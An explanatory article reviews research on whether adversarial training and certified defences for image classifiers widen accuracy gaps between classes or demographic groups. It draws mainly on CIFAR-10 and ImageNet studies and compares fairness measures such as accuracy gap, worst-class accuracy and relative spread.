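# Are adversarially and certifiably robust neural networks more biased against some groups?

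## What do robustness, certification and bias mean for a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, or class, from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. After ordinary training, a network does well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can usually make it fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Robust training methods are designed to prevent this. Since 2020, researchers have found that these methods often reduce accuracy far more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) warned that, in the same way, a robustly trained face identification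 system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others.

Testing that warning requires defining "robust" and "biased" carefully, because each term covers several quantities, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed this weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify them. They found such a change every time, and the altered pictures, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise does far less damage. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, noise that made the digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%, while the adversarial versions reduced it to zero.

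*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of invisible changes to the way their effects add up. A unit in a network multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n input values by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by εmn. A picture contains thousands of values, so the sum can grow a lot even though each shift is invisible.

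A claim of robustness is therefore meaningless without a limit on what the attacker may do, given as a norm and a radius. The norm is a way of measuring the size of a change δ to the picture x, and the perturbation radius ε is the largest size allowed. Most work in this field uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so the attacker can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or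 1,000 pixels by 8.

Much of the evidence on unequal robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes are of equal size, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain poor accuracy on cats. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a contest between two optimisations:

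min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. E is the average over all pictures. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Because the formula averages over pictures, it does not require the remaining loss to be spread evenly across the classes.

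Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from the original picture plus a small random change. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each colour value the direction that would make the loss rise. Next it moves every value one fixed step α in that direction. If a value has strayed further than ε from the original, the procedure pulls it back to the limit; this is the projection, written Π. Then the cycle repeats:

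xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked each picture with seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0–255 scale. They then updated the parameters as in ordinary training, but used the attacked pictures instead of the originals, and made a new attack each time a picture came up again. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates reduce the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

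Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

A second method, TRADES, makes the trade between the two kinds of accuracy adjustable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, the share of pictures that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

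robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong with no attacker present. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training objective:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

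The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on clean pictures. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on its attacked copy x′, regardless of the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

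They also built a toy problem in which the two aims conflict. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, and an attacker can't increase its error. It achieves the lowest robust error of any classifier by getting every point in one class right and every point in the other wrong.

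### Attacks and proofs

The 45.8% above is accuracy against one attack, and a better attack might lower it. For example, a network with very large output scores can have gradients that a computer rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the network looks robust. Dividing the scores by a constant makes the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They then combined two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other types into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 models from recent papers. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten points.

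RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's models with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. On average, clean accuracy in that category is 7.6 points lower than for an undefended network of the same or a closely related design. The highest realistic robust accuracy may be below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small test with human volunteers that people would score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its old label no longer fits.

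Certified methods prove that no attack, known or unknown, can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture by changing it within the radius. Testing shows only that the classifier withstood the attacks that were tried. Two families of certified methods are relevant here.

Randomized smoothing runs an existing classifier on many copies of a picture, each with heavy random noise added, and takes the majority vote. A small malicious change can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority survives it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the size of change it is guaranteed to survive, the certified ℓ2 radius, grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class. The program estimates the vote by sampling, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error, which the user can set as low as desired. Smoothing works with networks of any size or design, and in 2019 it was the only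 certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a far harder collection of photographs. However, it reduced accuracy considerably. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% and clean accuracy was 67%; at a radius of 3.0, they were 12% and 44%.

Certified training changes the network itself. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with adversarial training, which approximates the inner maximum, the worst-case loss over permitted changes, from the opposite direction. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on that loss, because PGD finds one harmful change and the worst possible change is at least as harmful. Certified training minimises an upper bound, which it computes by tracking the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, using interval arithmetic in the simplest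 version. If the correct class still scores highest in this worst-case estimate, that proves no permitted change to the picture can alter the classification. This training constrains the network heavily and considerably lowers its clean accuracy.

Both kinds of certificate err on the side of caution. A method may fail to certify a picture that no attacker could in fact flip. For one network, norm and radius, the figures therefore fall in a fixed order:

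certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a known attack ≤ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can usually be measured, but true robust accuracy usually can't. It lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The same order holds within each class. When two classes differ in certified accuracy, the class with the lower figure may be easier to attack, or the proof technique may work less well on its images.

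### Measuring inequality

The three kinds of accuracy all have a version for each class. For class c:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures of class c that the network classifies as c.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies as c under a stated attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies as c with a proof that no change within the radius alters the answer.

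Overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, weighted by class size; on CIFAR-10 the weights are equal. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the error decomposition behind TRADES also applies to each class, so a class's robust error is its clean error plus its boundary error. Low robust accuracy on cats can mean that the network misclassifies clean pictures of cats, or that it classifies them correctly but only by a small margin.

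Researchers can combine ten class accuracies into one measure of inequality in several ways. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst class, in percentage points. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of the ten accuracies, regardless of the highest. Relative spread, as used here, is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean. An invented example with two groups of pictures shows how much the choice of measure matters.

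| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Accuracy gap | Worst accuracy | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 70% | 12.5% |
| Model Q | 50% | 36% | 43% | 14 points | 36% | 16.3% |

Model Q is more equal than model P by accuracy gap but less equal by relative spread, because a 14-point gap is larger relative to an average accuracy of only 43%. Model P is much better by worst accuracy, since even its worse-off group has higher accuracy than either group under Q. If Q had scored 50% and 46%, its relative spread would have been about 4%, and P would have been better only by worst accuracy.

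Relative spread also depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. With error rates, it is 50% for P and about 12% for Q, which reverses their ranking. Robust accuracy is nearly always much lower than clean accuracy, so comparing inequality before and after an attack is like comparing P with Q. Two researchers can therefore correctly report opposite trends for the same networks if one uses accuracies and the other uses error rates.

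### Three meanings of "bias"

The most familiar complaint about classifiers is unequal clean accuracy, which means they work better for some classes or groups than for others even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues say a classifier has equalized accuracy when this gap is absent, and equalized robustness when every class has about the same error under attack. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other.

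Unequal decisions are a separate matter. They arise when a classifier's output is a benefit or a burden for a person, as when a bank uses one to approve loans. Demographic parity requires that the bank approve the same share of applicants in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among those applicants who would in fact repay:

demographic parity: P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

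equal opportunity: P(approve | would repay, group A) = P(approve | would repay, group B)

Equal opportunity requires a classifier to be equally accurate across groups on the people who deserve a yes, such as loan applicants who would repay. Demographic parity requires it to approve each group at the same rate, so even a classifier that makes no errors violates it when the groups repay at different rates. Neither measure is very relevant to CIFAR-10, because none of its labels is a favorable outcome for anyone.

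All of these decision measures depend only on outputs, and Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fairness Through Robustness* that they miss how close each group lies to the decision boundary. In their toy example, a classifier gets every point right, so accuracy is equal across two subgroups. But the boundary runs close to one of them, and an attacker with a fixed budget can flip the predictions for 70% of its members and 30% of the other's. Moving the boundary brings both figures to 30% without changing any output on clean data. They call it robustness bias when the members of one group lie markedly closer to the boundary, or markedly further from it, than everyone else. To measure it, they compute the share of each group's correctly classified members that lies further than a distance τ from the boundary, and compare these shares as τ varies. Counting only correct answers takes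 differences in clean accuracy out of the comparison.

Nanda and colleagues apply the definition to any way of dividing up a dataset, whether by class or by a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. The two divisions are easy to confuse. One of their datasets, UTKFace, consists of photographs of faces, and the network has to predict the age bracket. The age brackets are the classes; the demographic groups are the people of a given race or gender. In one pair of pictures that they show, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 could alter the predicted age of a Black woman, while a change of the same size left the prediction for a white man as it was. (They add that guessing age from a face is a flawed task to begin with.)

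Training treats the two divisions very differently. The class label y appears in every objective above, and the network's whole job is to draw boundaries between classes. Race and gender appear in none of them. A demographic group usually has members in every class, so its accuracy is a mixture:

accuracy of group g = sum over classes c of (share of g in class c) × (accuracy on members of g in class c)

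A large accuracy gap between classes may therefore produce no gap between groups, if each group has the same mix of classes and the network is equally accurate on both groups within each class. It may also produce a gap between groups, if one group's members fall mostly into the hard classes. A network can also be less accurate on one group within every class even when its average accuracy is the same across classes. Class and demographic group coincide only when the classifier's task is to predict the sensitive attribute itself, as with a network that labels faces male or female.

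## Does adversarial training widen the accuracy gap between classes?

Adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes substantially on CIFAR-10. Three research groups reported in 2020 and 2021 that it lowers accuracy several times as much for some classes as for others, and later studies have found the same pattern in other networks. The effect is much smaller on ImageNet. It is also hard to interpret, because adversarial training lowers average accuracy too, and a network that makes more mistakes overall may have wider gaps for that reason alone.

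### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Xu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network, PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ordinary training and once with PGD adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then measured each class's error rate on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Increase in points | Error under attack, adversarial training |
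|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 44.9% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 68.4% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.7 | 74.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 47.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 42.3% |

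On clean images, the accuracy gap between cars and cats grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Every class lost accuracy, and cats, which had the highest error to begin with, lost the most.

Under attack, the ordinary network got every picture in every class wrong, so its accuracy gap was zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for all ten classes, but by unequal amounts, which opened a gap of 48.4 points. Ships lost 2.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 59.2 points under attack, while cats lost 23.5 and gained 17.3.

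These figures come from the full class-by-class table in the paper's appendix. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues give a slightly different clean error for cats, 32.8% in the main text and 33.8% in a summary table. The test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so chance alone could move an error rate near 33% by about three points either way. Both differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly 29 points.

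Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, another dataset and another norm. In a wider, 28-layer network (WRN28), the clean gap grew from 8.1 to 21.3 points, and dogs narrowly replaced cats as the worst class. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the clean gap grew from 3.4 to 13.6 points. The digit 1 was the easiest and 8 the hardest under both kinds of training. Under attack, the gaps were 47.9 points for the wider network and 34.9 for SVHN. Training against ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 0.5 also produced large differences between CIFAR-10 classes.

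### Networks, datasets and training settings

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues asked how general the pattern is. After a preliminary look at CIFAR-10, they set out their questions and methods in a proposal before running the main experiments, which makes it harder to select convenient results.

For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average. They then compared pairs of networks by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the same classes are strong and weak in the same proportions and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The similarity between every pair of network designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and above 0.88 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). The lowest similarity was 0.64, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where networks make few errors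 to compare. Changing the optimisation algorithm, the learning-rate schedule or the penalty on large weights barely affected the pattern, with similarities above 0.97.

Most of those checks used ordinary networks, so they are good evidence that the dataset determines which classes are hard, but not that adversarial training widens the gap everywhere. Benz and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and did the same with two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In both comparisons, class accuracies deviated more from the average in the adversarially trained network, but the pattern of strong and weak classes was similar. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks of different designs also had patterns close to one another's, with similarities above 0.92.

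They then tried a remedy from research on long-tailed data, in which a few common classes supply most of the examples. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common classes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Long Tail* that most methods for adversarial training on long-tailed data rely on a loss function that adjusts each class's score for its frequency. This adjustment has no effect on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally frequent.

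Benz and colleagues therefore weighted the classes by accuracy instead of frequency. After each pass through the training data, they raised the weight of every below-average class by 0.05 and lowered the other weights by 0.05. In the adversarially trained network, this narrowed the gap between average and worst-class accuracy on clean pictures from about 30 points to about 10, but average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

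Average accuracy fell more under attack, from 48.8% to 40.2%, while the worst class, cats, went from more than 30 points below average to about 15 below. Cats gained about 7 points, so the other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average, which accounts for much of the narrower gap.

A cruder version fixed the weight on the cat class in advance and left the other classes' weights unchanged. With ordinary training, a weight of 10 raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to only 84.1%. A weight of 100 raised it to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%.

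### Which classes the network confuses

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks on six datasets and counted how often attacks made the networks mistake each class for each of the others. The confusions were mostly between similar classes, such as 6 and 8 in SVHN or cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and about equally common in both directions.

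For example, they attacked 1,000 cat pictures on a network trained with TRADES. The network still recognised 262 as cats. It labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, but only 97 as airplanes, cars, ships or trucks.

To test how much of the cat class's vulnerability came from confusion with dogs, Tian and colleagues removed all the dogs from the training data and trained again. Of the 200 cat images that the attack had originally caused to be misclassified as dogs, 119 now withstood it, so most had been vulnerable only to being misclassified as dogs. In a milder intervention, they kept the dogs but cut the weight of the TRADES robustness term for that class from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs.

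Backgrounds also affect robust accuracy. The cat images that the network classified most robustly had plain white backgrounds, and when Tian and colleagues put white backgrounds behind all the test cats, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. However, they changed only pictures of cats, so the network may simply be using white as a cue for "cat", which would cause errors on other animals.

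They also tested each of four versions of adversarial training against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cars were the most robust class and cats the least in all twenty combinations. Stronger attacks widened the gap, because most of their extra successes were on the weak classes. For the network trained with standard adversarial training, switching from a single-step attack to PGD lowered robust accuracy by 9.6 points for cars and 16.2 for cats.

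An attacker can deliberately exploit the gap between classes, and plain PGD can make that gap look smaller than it is. On pictures from the weak classes, a network often spreads its confidence almost evenly over several answers, so the gradient gives PGD a poor direction. Tian and colleagues multiplied the network's output scores by a constant while computing the attack, which sharpens the differences between the answers. On a network trained with hypersphere embedding, which leaves its confidences especially even, this lowered average robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Robust accuracy fell by 24.9 points on deer and 16.9 on cats, but only 3.6 on horses.

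Tian and colleagues report that the variance between CIFAR-10 classes was 28 times as high after adversarial training (26 times by their own figures) and the gap five times as large, but both numbers compare the ordinary network on clean pictures with the robust network under attack. The table from Xu and colleagues also gives a fivefold increase under this mismatched comparison, but a threefold increase when both networks are tested on clean pictures. Tian and colleagues' comparison shows a much smaller proportional increase on datasets where ordinary networks are already very uneven, with the gap going from 30 to 44 points on CIFAR-100 and from 68 to 78 on ImageNet.

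### Replications since 2025

The CIFAR-10 result also holds under stronger attacks. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked an 18-layer network with 100 steps of PGD and found that cats and deer were the most vulnerable classes. They also measured the variance between classes under AutoAttack.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class in 17 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all built to resist ℓ2 attacks. The score is how far the network's confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the runner-up. They treat it as a guaranteed minimum for how much an attacker must change an image to fool the network. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten.

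Some of those networks were trained on extra real pictures or on pictures generated by another AI model, and cats were their weakest class too. Extra data may still narrow the gap. One network has versions with and without it, and with the extra data the score for cats rose from 0.242 to 0.335, while the score for cars rose only from 0.628 to 0.654. This is only one comparison, and the score is a loose guide to robustness. Before calibration, its ranking of the 17 networks had a correlation of only 0.66 with the leaderboard's.

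Two studies from 2025 compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, gave a trained ResNet-50 ten further passes of adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. Its average clean error rose from 20.9% to 32.2%. The standard deviation of the class errors rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points, or from 12.8 to 15.2 with a corrected set of labels. Class errors also spread out on CIFAR-10, but the change here is modest. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified 94.1% of images, which again left little room for differences between classes.

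Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 public ImageNet models, including vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. Their "class balance" score measures how much the network's accuracy and average confidence vary across classes, with 1 meaning that neither varies. They compared 11 adversarially trained networks with matched ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks had lower average accuracy (74% versus 82%) and slightly lower class balance (0.78 versus 0.80). The difference in balance is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

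Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures and classify a new picture by matching it to the class names, scored 0.90 for class balance, against 0.79 for comparable ordinary networks. But they had no adversarial training and kept even less of their accuracy under attack than the ordinary networks did, so their score doesn't show that a robust network can avoid the problem. The high score may also come from the confidence half of the measure. A model that was equally confident about every class would score 0.90 even if its class accuracies had a standard deviation of 19 points, more than the 15.7 points of Amerehi and Healy's ordinary ResNet-50.

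None of these studies includes the network that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Most of the networks that Shah and colleagues scored date from 2019 to 2021. If the leading network's errors under attack were divided among the classes as in Xu and colleagues' table, it would fail on about 37% of cats and 15% of cars. The gap would be less than half as wide as in 2021, but still large. This is only an extrapolation, which can't be checked until someone publishes the network's accuracy on each class.

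### Is the wider gap just a result of lower accuracy?

Xu and colleagues raised this objection themselves, asking whether the disparity was "only a natural outcome of the model's worse average accuracy". They answered with a mathematical example with one easy and one hard class, in which adversarial training lowers accuracy on the hard class without changing the average error much. The example proves that such an effect is possible, but it can't show how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from it.

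In the paper's tables, adversarial training raised the 18-layer network's average clean error from 5.8% to 16.2%, or about 2.8 times the original. If it had multiplied every class's error by 2.8, the gap between cars and cats would have grown from 9.5 to roughly 26.7 points. It actually grew to 28.7 points.

| Network and dataset | Clean gap, ordinary training | Gap if all errors grew in proportion | Actual gap, adversarial training |
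|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 points | 26.7 points | 28.7 points |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 points | 21.1 points | 21.3 points |
| PreAct-ResNet18, SVHN | 3.4 points | 9.0 points | 13.6 points |

On CIFAR-10, proportional growth in errors accounts for nearly all of the wider gap between the best and worst class. It does not account for every class in between, since errors grew by a factor of 3.6 on birds but only 1.8 on ships. On SVHN, proportional growth leaves about a third of the final gap unexplained.

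In Amerehi and Healy's ImageNet results, by contrast, average error grew by 54% but the spread between classes grew by only 14%. This may be partly because classes with very high error have little room to get worse.

Proportional growth is only one definition of a neutral loss of accuracy. If neutral means that every class loses the same number of points, adversarial training is far from neutral on CIFAR-10. A better comparison would be with an ordinary network that has the same average accuracy as the robust one. None of these studies was designed to make that comparison, but Hesse and colleagues published accuracy and class balance for each of their models, so some of their robust and ordinary models can be matched on average accuracy.

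| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Adversarially trained networks | Class balance | Ordinary networks | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | ViT-B/16, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-L | 0.79 each | ResNet-101, ViT-L/32, CrossViT-9, MnasNet-1.3 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.81 |
| 73% | ViT-S/16, ConvNeXt-T | 0.78 each | ResNet-34, PiT-Ti, ShuffleNet-v2 | 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 |
| 68% | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.74 | MobileNetV3-Small, MnasNet-0.5 | 0.74, 0.75 |

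At equal accuracy, the robust networks have about the same class balance as the ordinary ones. This is consistent with the strong correlation between accuracy and class balance that Hesse and colleagues found across all 326 models. On ImageNet, the lower class balance of adversarially trained networks appears to be in line with their lower accuracy.

The matched comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness, though. Many of the robust networks have newer designs than the ordinary ones they are matched with, and newer designs may be better balanced regardless of robustness. The score also includes confidence, so if robust networks are less confident overall, it would make them look better balanced than they are.

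Lower accuracy also does not always widen the gap. The weighting scheme of Benz and colleagues reduced average accuracy but narrowed the gap. Which classes suffer depends on what is lowering the network's accuracy. When Benz and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images in ways that involve no attacker, dogs, not cats, were the weakest class under most of the corruptions. Under heavy random noise, the network labeled so many other images as frogs that its accuracy on frogs was strikingly high.

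An easy, direct test on CIFAR-10 would be to limit an ordinary network to about 84% accuracy, by training it on fewer pictures or stopping its training early, and then compare its error in each class with the adversarially trained network's. This would answer the question only for clean pictures. Accuracies can't be matched this way under attack at 8/255, because ordinary networks then have no accuracy in any class.

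## Does more robustness mean more inequality between classes?

More robust networks usually have wider accuracy gaps between classes in percentage points, but smaller gaps relative to their average accuracy. Both can happen in the same networks because the average often grows faster than the gap. The weakest classes usually become more robust too, though by less than the others. The main exception was an experiment where training against stronger attacks made a network less accurate on attacked pictures of cats.

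### Training at larger radii

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested the effect of strengthening the training attack. They adversarially trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, then attacked every network at 16/255 and 20/255, both well above the usual 8/255. They used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every colour value by the full radius in a single step, while 20-step PGD and C&W work in many small steps.

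A larger training radius raised both average robust accuracy and the variance between classes for every network and attack. Ma and colleagues found the same trend with TRADES and on CIFAR-100. They also reported robust accuracy on four classes for ResNet50 under FGSM at 16/255.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes | Standard deviation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
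| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

The variance roughly tripled. Ships gained 28.2 points and horses 11.5, while cats lost 4.2 and deer 3.8. The other six classes must have risen on average from about 31% to 46%. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training sacrifices the vulnerable classes to raise the average, and they prove a similar result for a simple linear classifier.

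The figures have no error bars, so it is unclear how much retraining the networks would change them. But accuracy on cats fell at every step, and the total drop is more than three times what the random choice of 1,000 test pictures would typically produce.

The choice of attack is a bigger problem. The network trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of 28.9% under FGSM but only 3.3% under PGD, a stronger attack, at the same radius. Nearly nine in ten of the pictures it classified correctly under FGSM would therefore have been misclassified under PGD. For the network trained at 16/255, the share is about four in ten. FGSM thus overstates the robustness of the network trained at 4/255 far more, and most of that network's 12.0% accuracy on cats might disappear under PGD.

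Under PGD, the 4/255 network's average accuracy was 3.3%. Its weakest class can't have been above that average, so accuracy on that class could have fallen by at most 3.3 points, and it may well have risen. Ma and colleagues' figures for individual classes come from FGSM, a weak attack, so they show an outright loss of accuracy on cats only under that attack.

The loss is also measured against a network that already had some adversarial training. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, all ten classes gained robust accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

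### Relative spread in the same experiments

Ma and colleagues measured inequality only by variance. Using relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the average) leads to a different conclusion for most of their results. The table below compares networks trained at 4/255 with networks trained at 16/255, all attacked at 16/255.

| Network and attack | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation between classes | Relative spread |
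|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, PGD | 3.5% → 22.5% | 3.2 → 11.3 points | 89% → 50% |
| ResNet50, PGD | 3.3% → 23.9% | 2.6 → 12.4 points | 79% → 52% |
| ResNet18, FGSM | 29.0% → 42.9% | 13.8 → 18.8 points | 47% → 44% |
| ResNet50, FGSM | 28.9% → 41.3% | 11.1 → 19.7 points | 39% → 48% |

For ResNet18 under PGD, the variance grew almost thirteenfold while relative spread fell by nearly half. Most of that fall came early, with relative spread at 63% at a training radius of 8/255 and 51% at 12/255, after which it barely changed. Under FGSM, ResNet18's relative spread fell to 39% at 8/255, then rose to slightly below where it started. Of the four cases, only ResNet50 under FGSM had a higher relative spread at 16/255 than at 4/255.

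Variance is a poor way to compare networks when one of them fails on nearly everything. If the ResNet18 trained at 4/255 had got all its correct answers under PGD from a single class, with 35% accuracy on that class and 0% on the other nine, its results would be as unequal as its average accuracy allows. Its variance would still be 0.0113, lower than the 0.0128 of the network trained at 16/255.

In general, the average accuracy m, written as a fraction, limits both measures:

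variance ≤ m(1 − m)

relative spread ≤ √((1 − m)/m)

As average robust accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, the limit on variance rises from zero to its maximum, so classes can differ more in percentage points. Above 50% the limit falls, reaching zero again at 100%. On MNIST, for example, Tian and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points between the best and worst digits in a network with more than 95% robust accuracy, compared with 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

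The maximum possible relative spread keeps falling as accuracy rises, so this measure tends to make more robust networks look fairer. Computing it from error rates instead of accuracies tends to make them look less fair. For ResNet18 under PGD, relative spread rises from 3% to 15% when computed from error rates but falls from 89% to 50% when computed from accuracies.

Worst-class accuracy avoids these distortions because it doesn't depend on the other classes. It is also the most useful measure for anyone who needs a minimum level of protection for every class. But it can't show whether the other classes are gaining much more.

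### Networks on the RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) concludes, contrary to Ma and colleagues, that making networks more robust reduces the disparities between classes. It compares the robust accuracy of publicly available CIFAR-10 networks on each class under a shortened version of AutoAttack. Among networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the relative spread between classes fell almost in a straight line as average robust accuracy rose. It also fell among networks built to resist ℓ2 attacks.

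Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Relative spread tends to fall as accuracy rises, so it can fall even if the gap in percentage points does not narrow. Ma and colleagues also changed only one training setting and kept the network design fixed, while the leaderboard networks vary in size, training method and amount of data. A trend across the leaderboard can't show which of these differences made the classes more equal.

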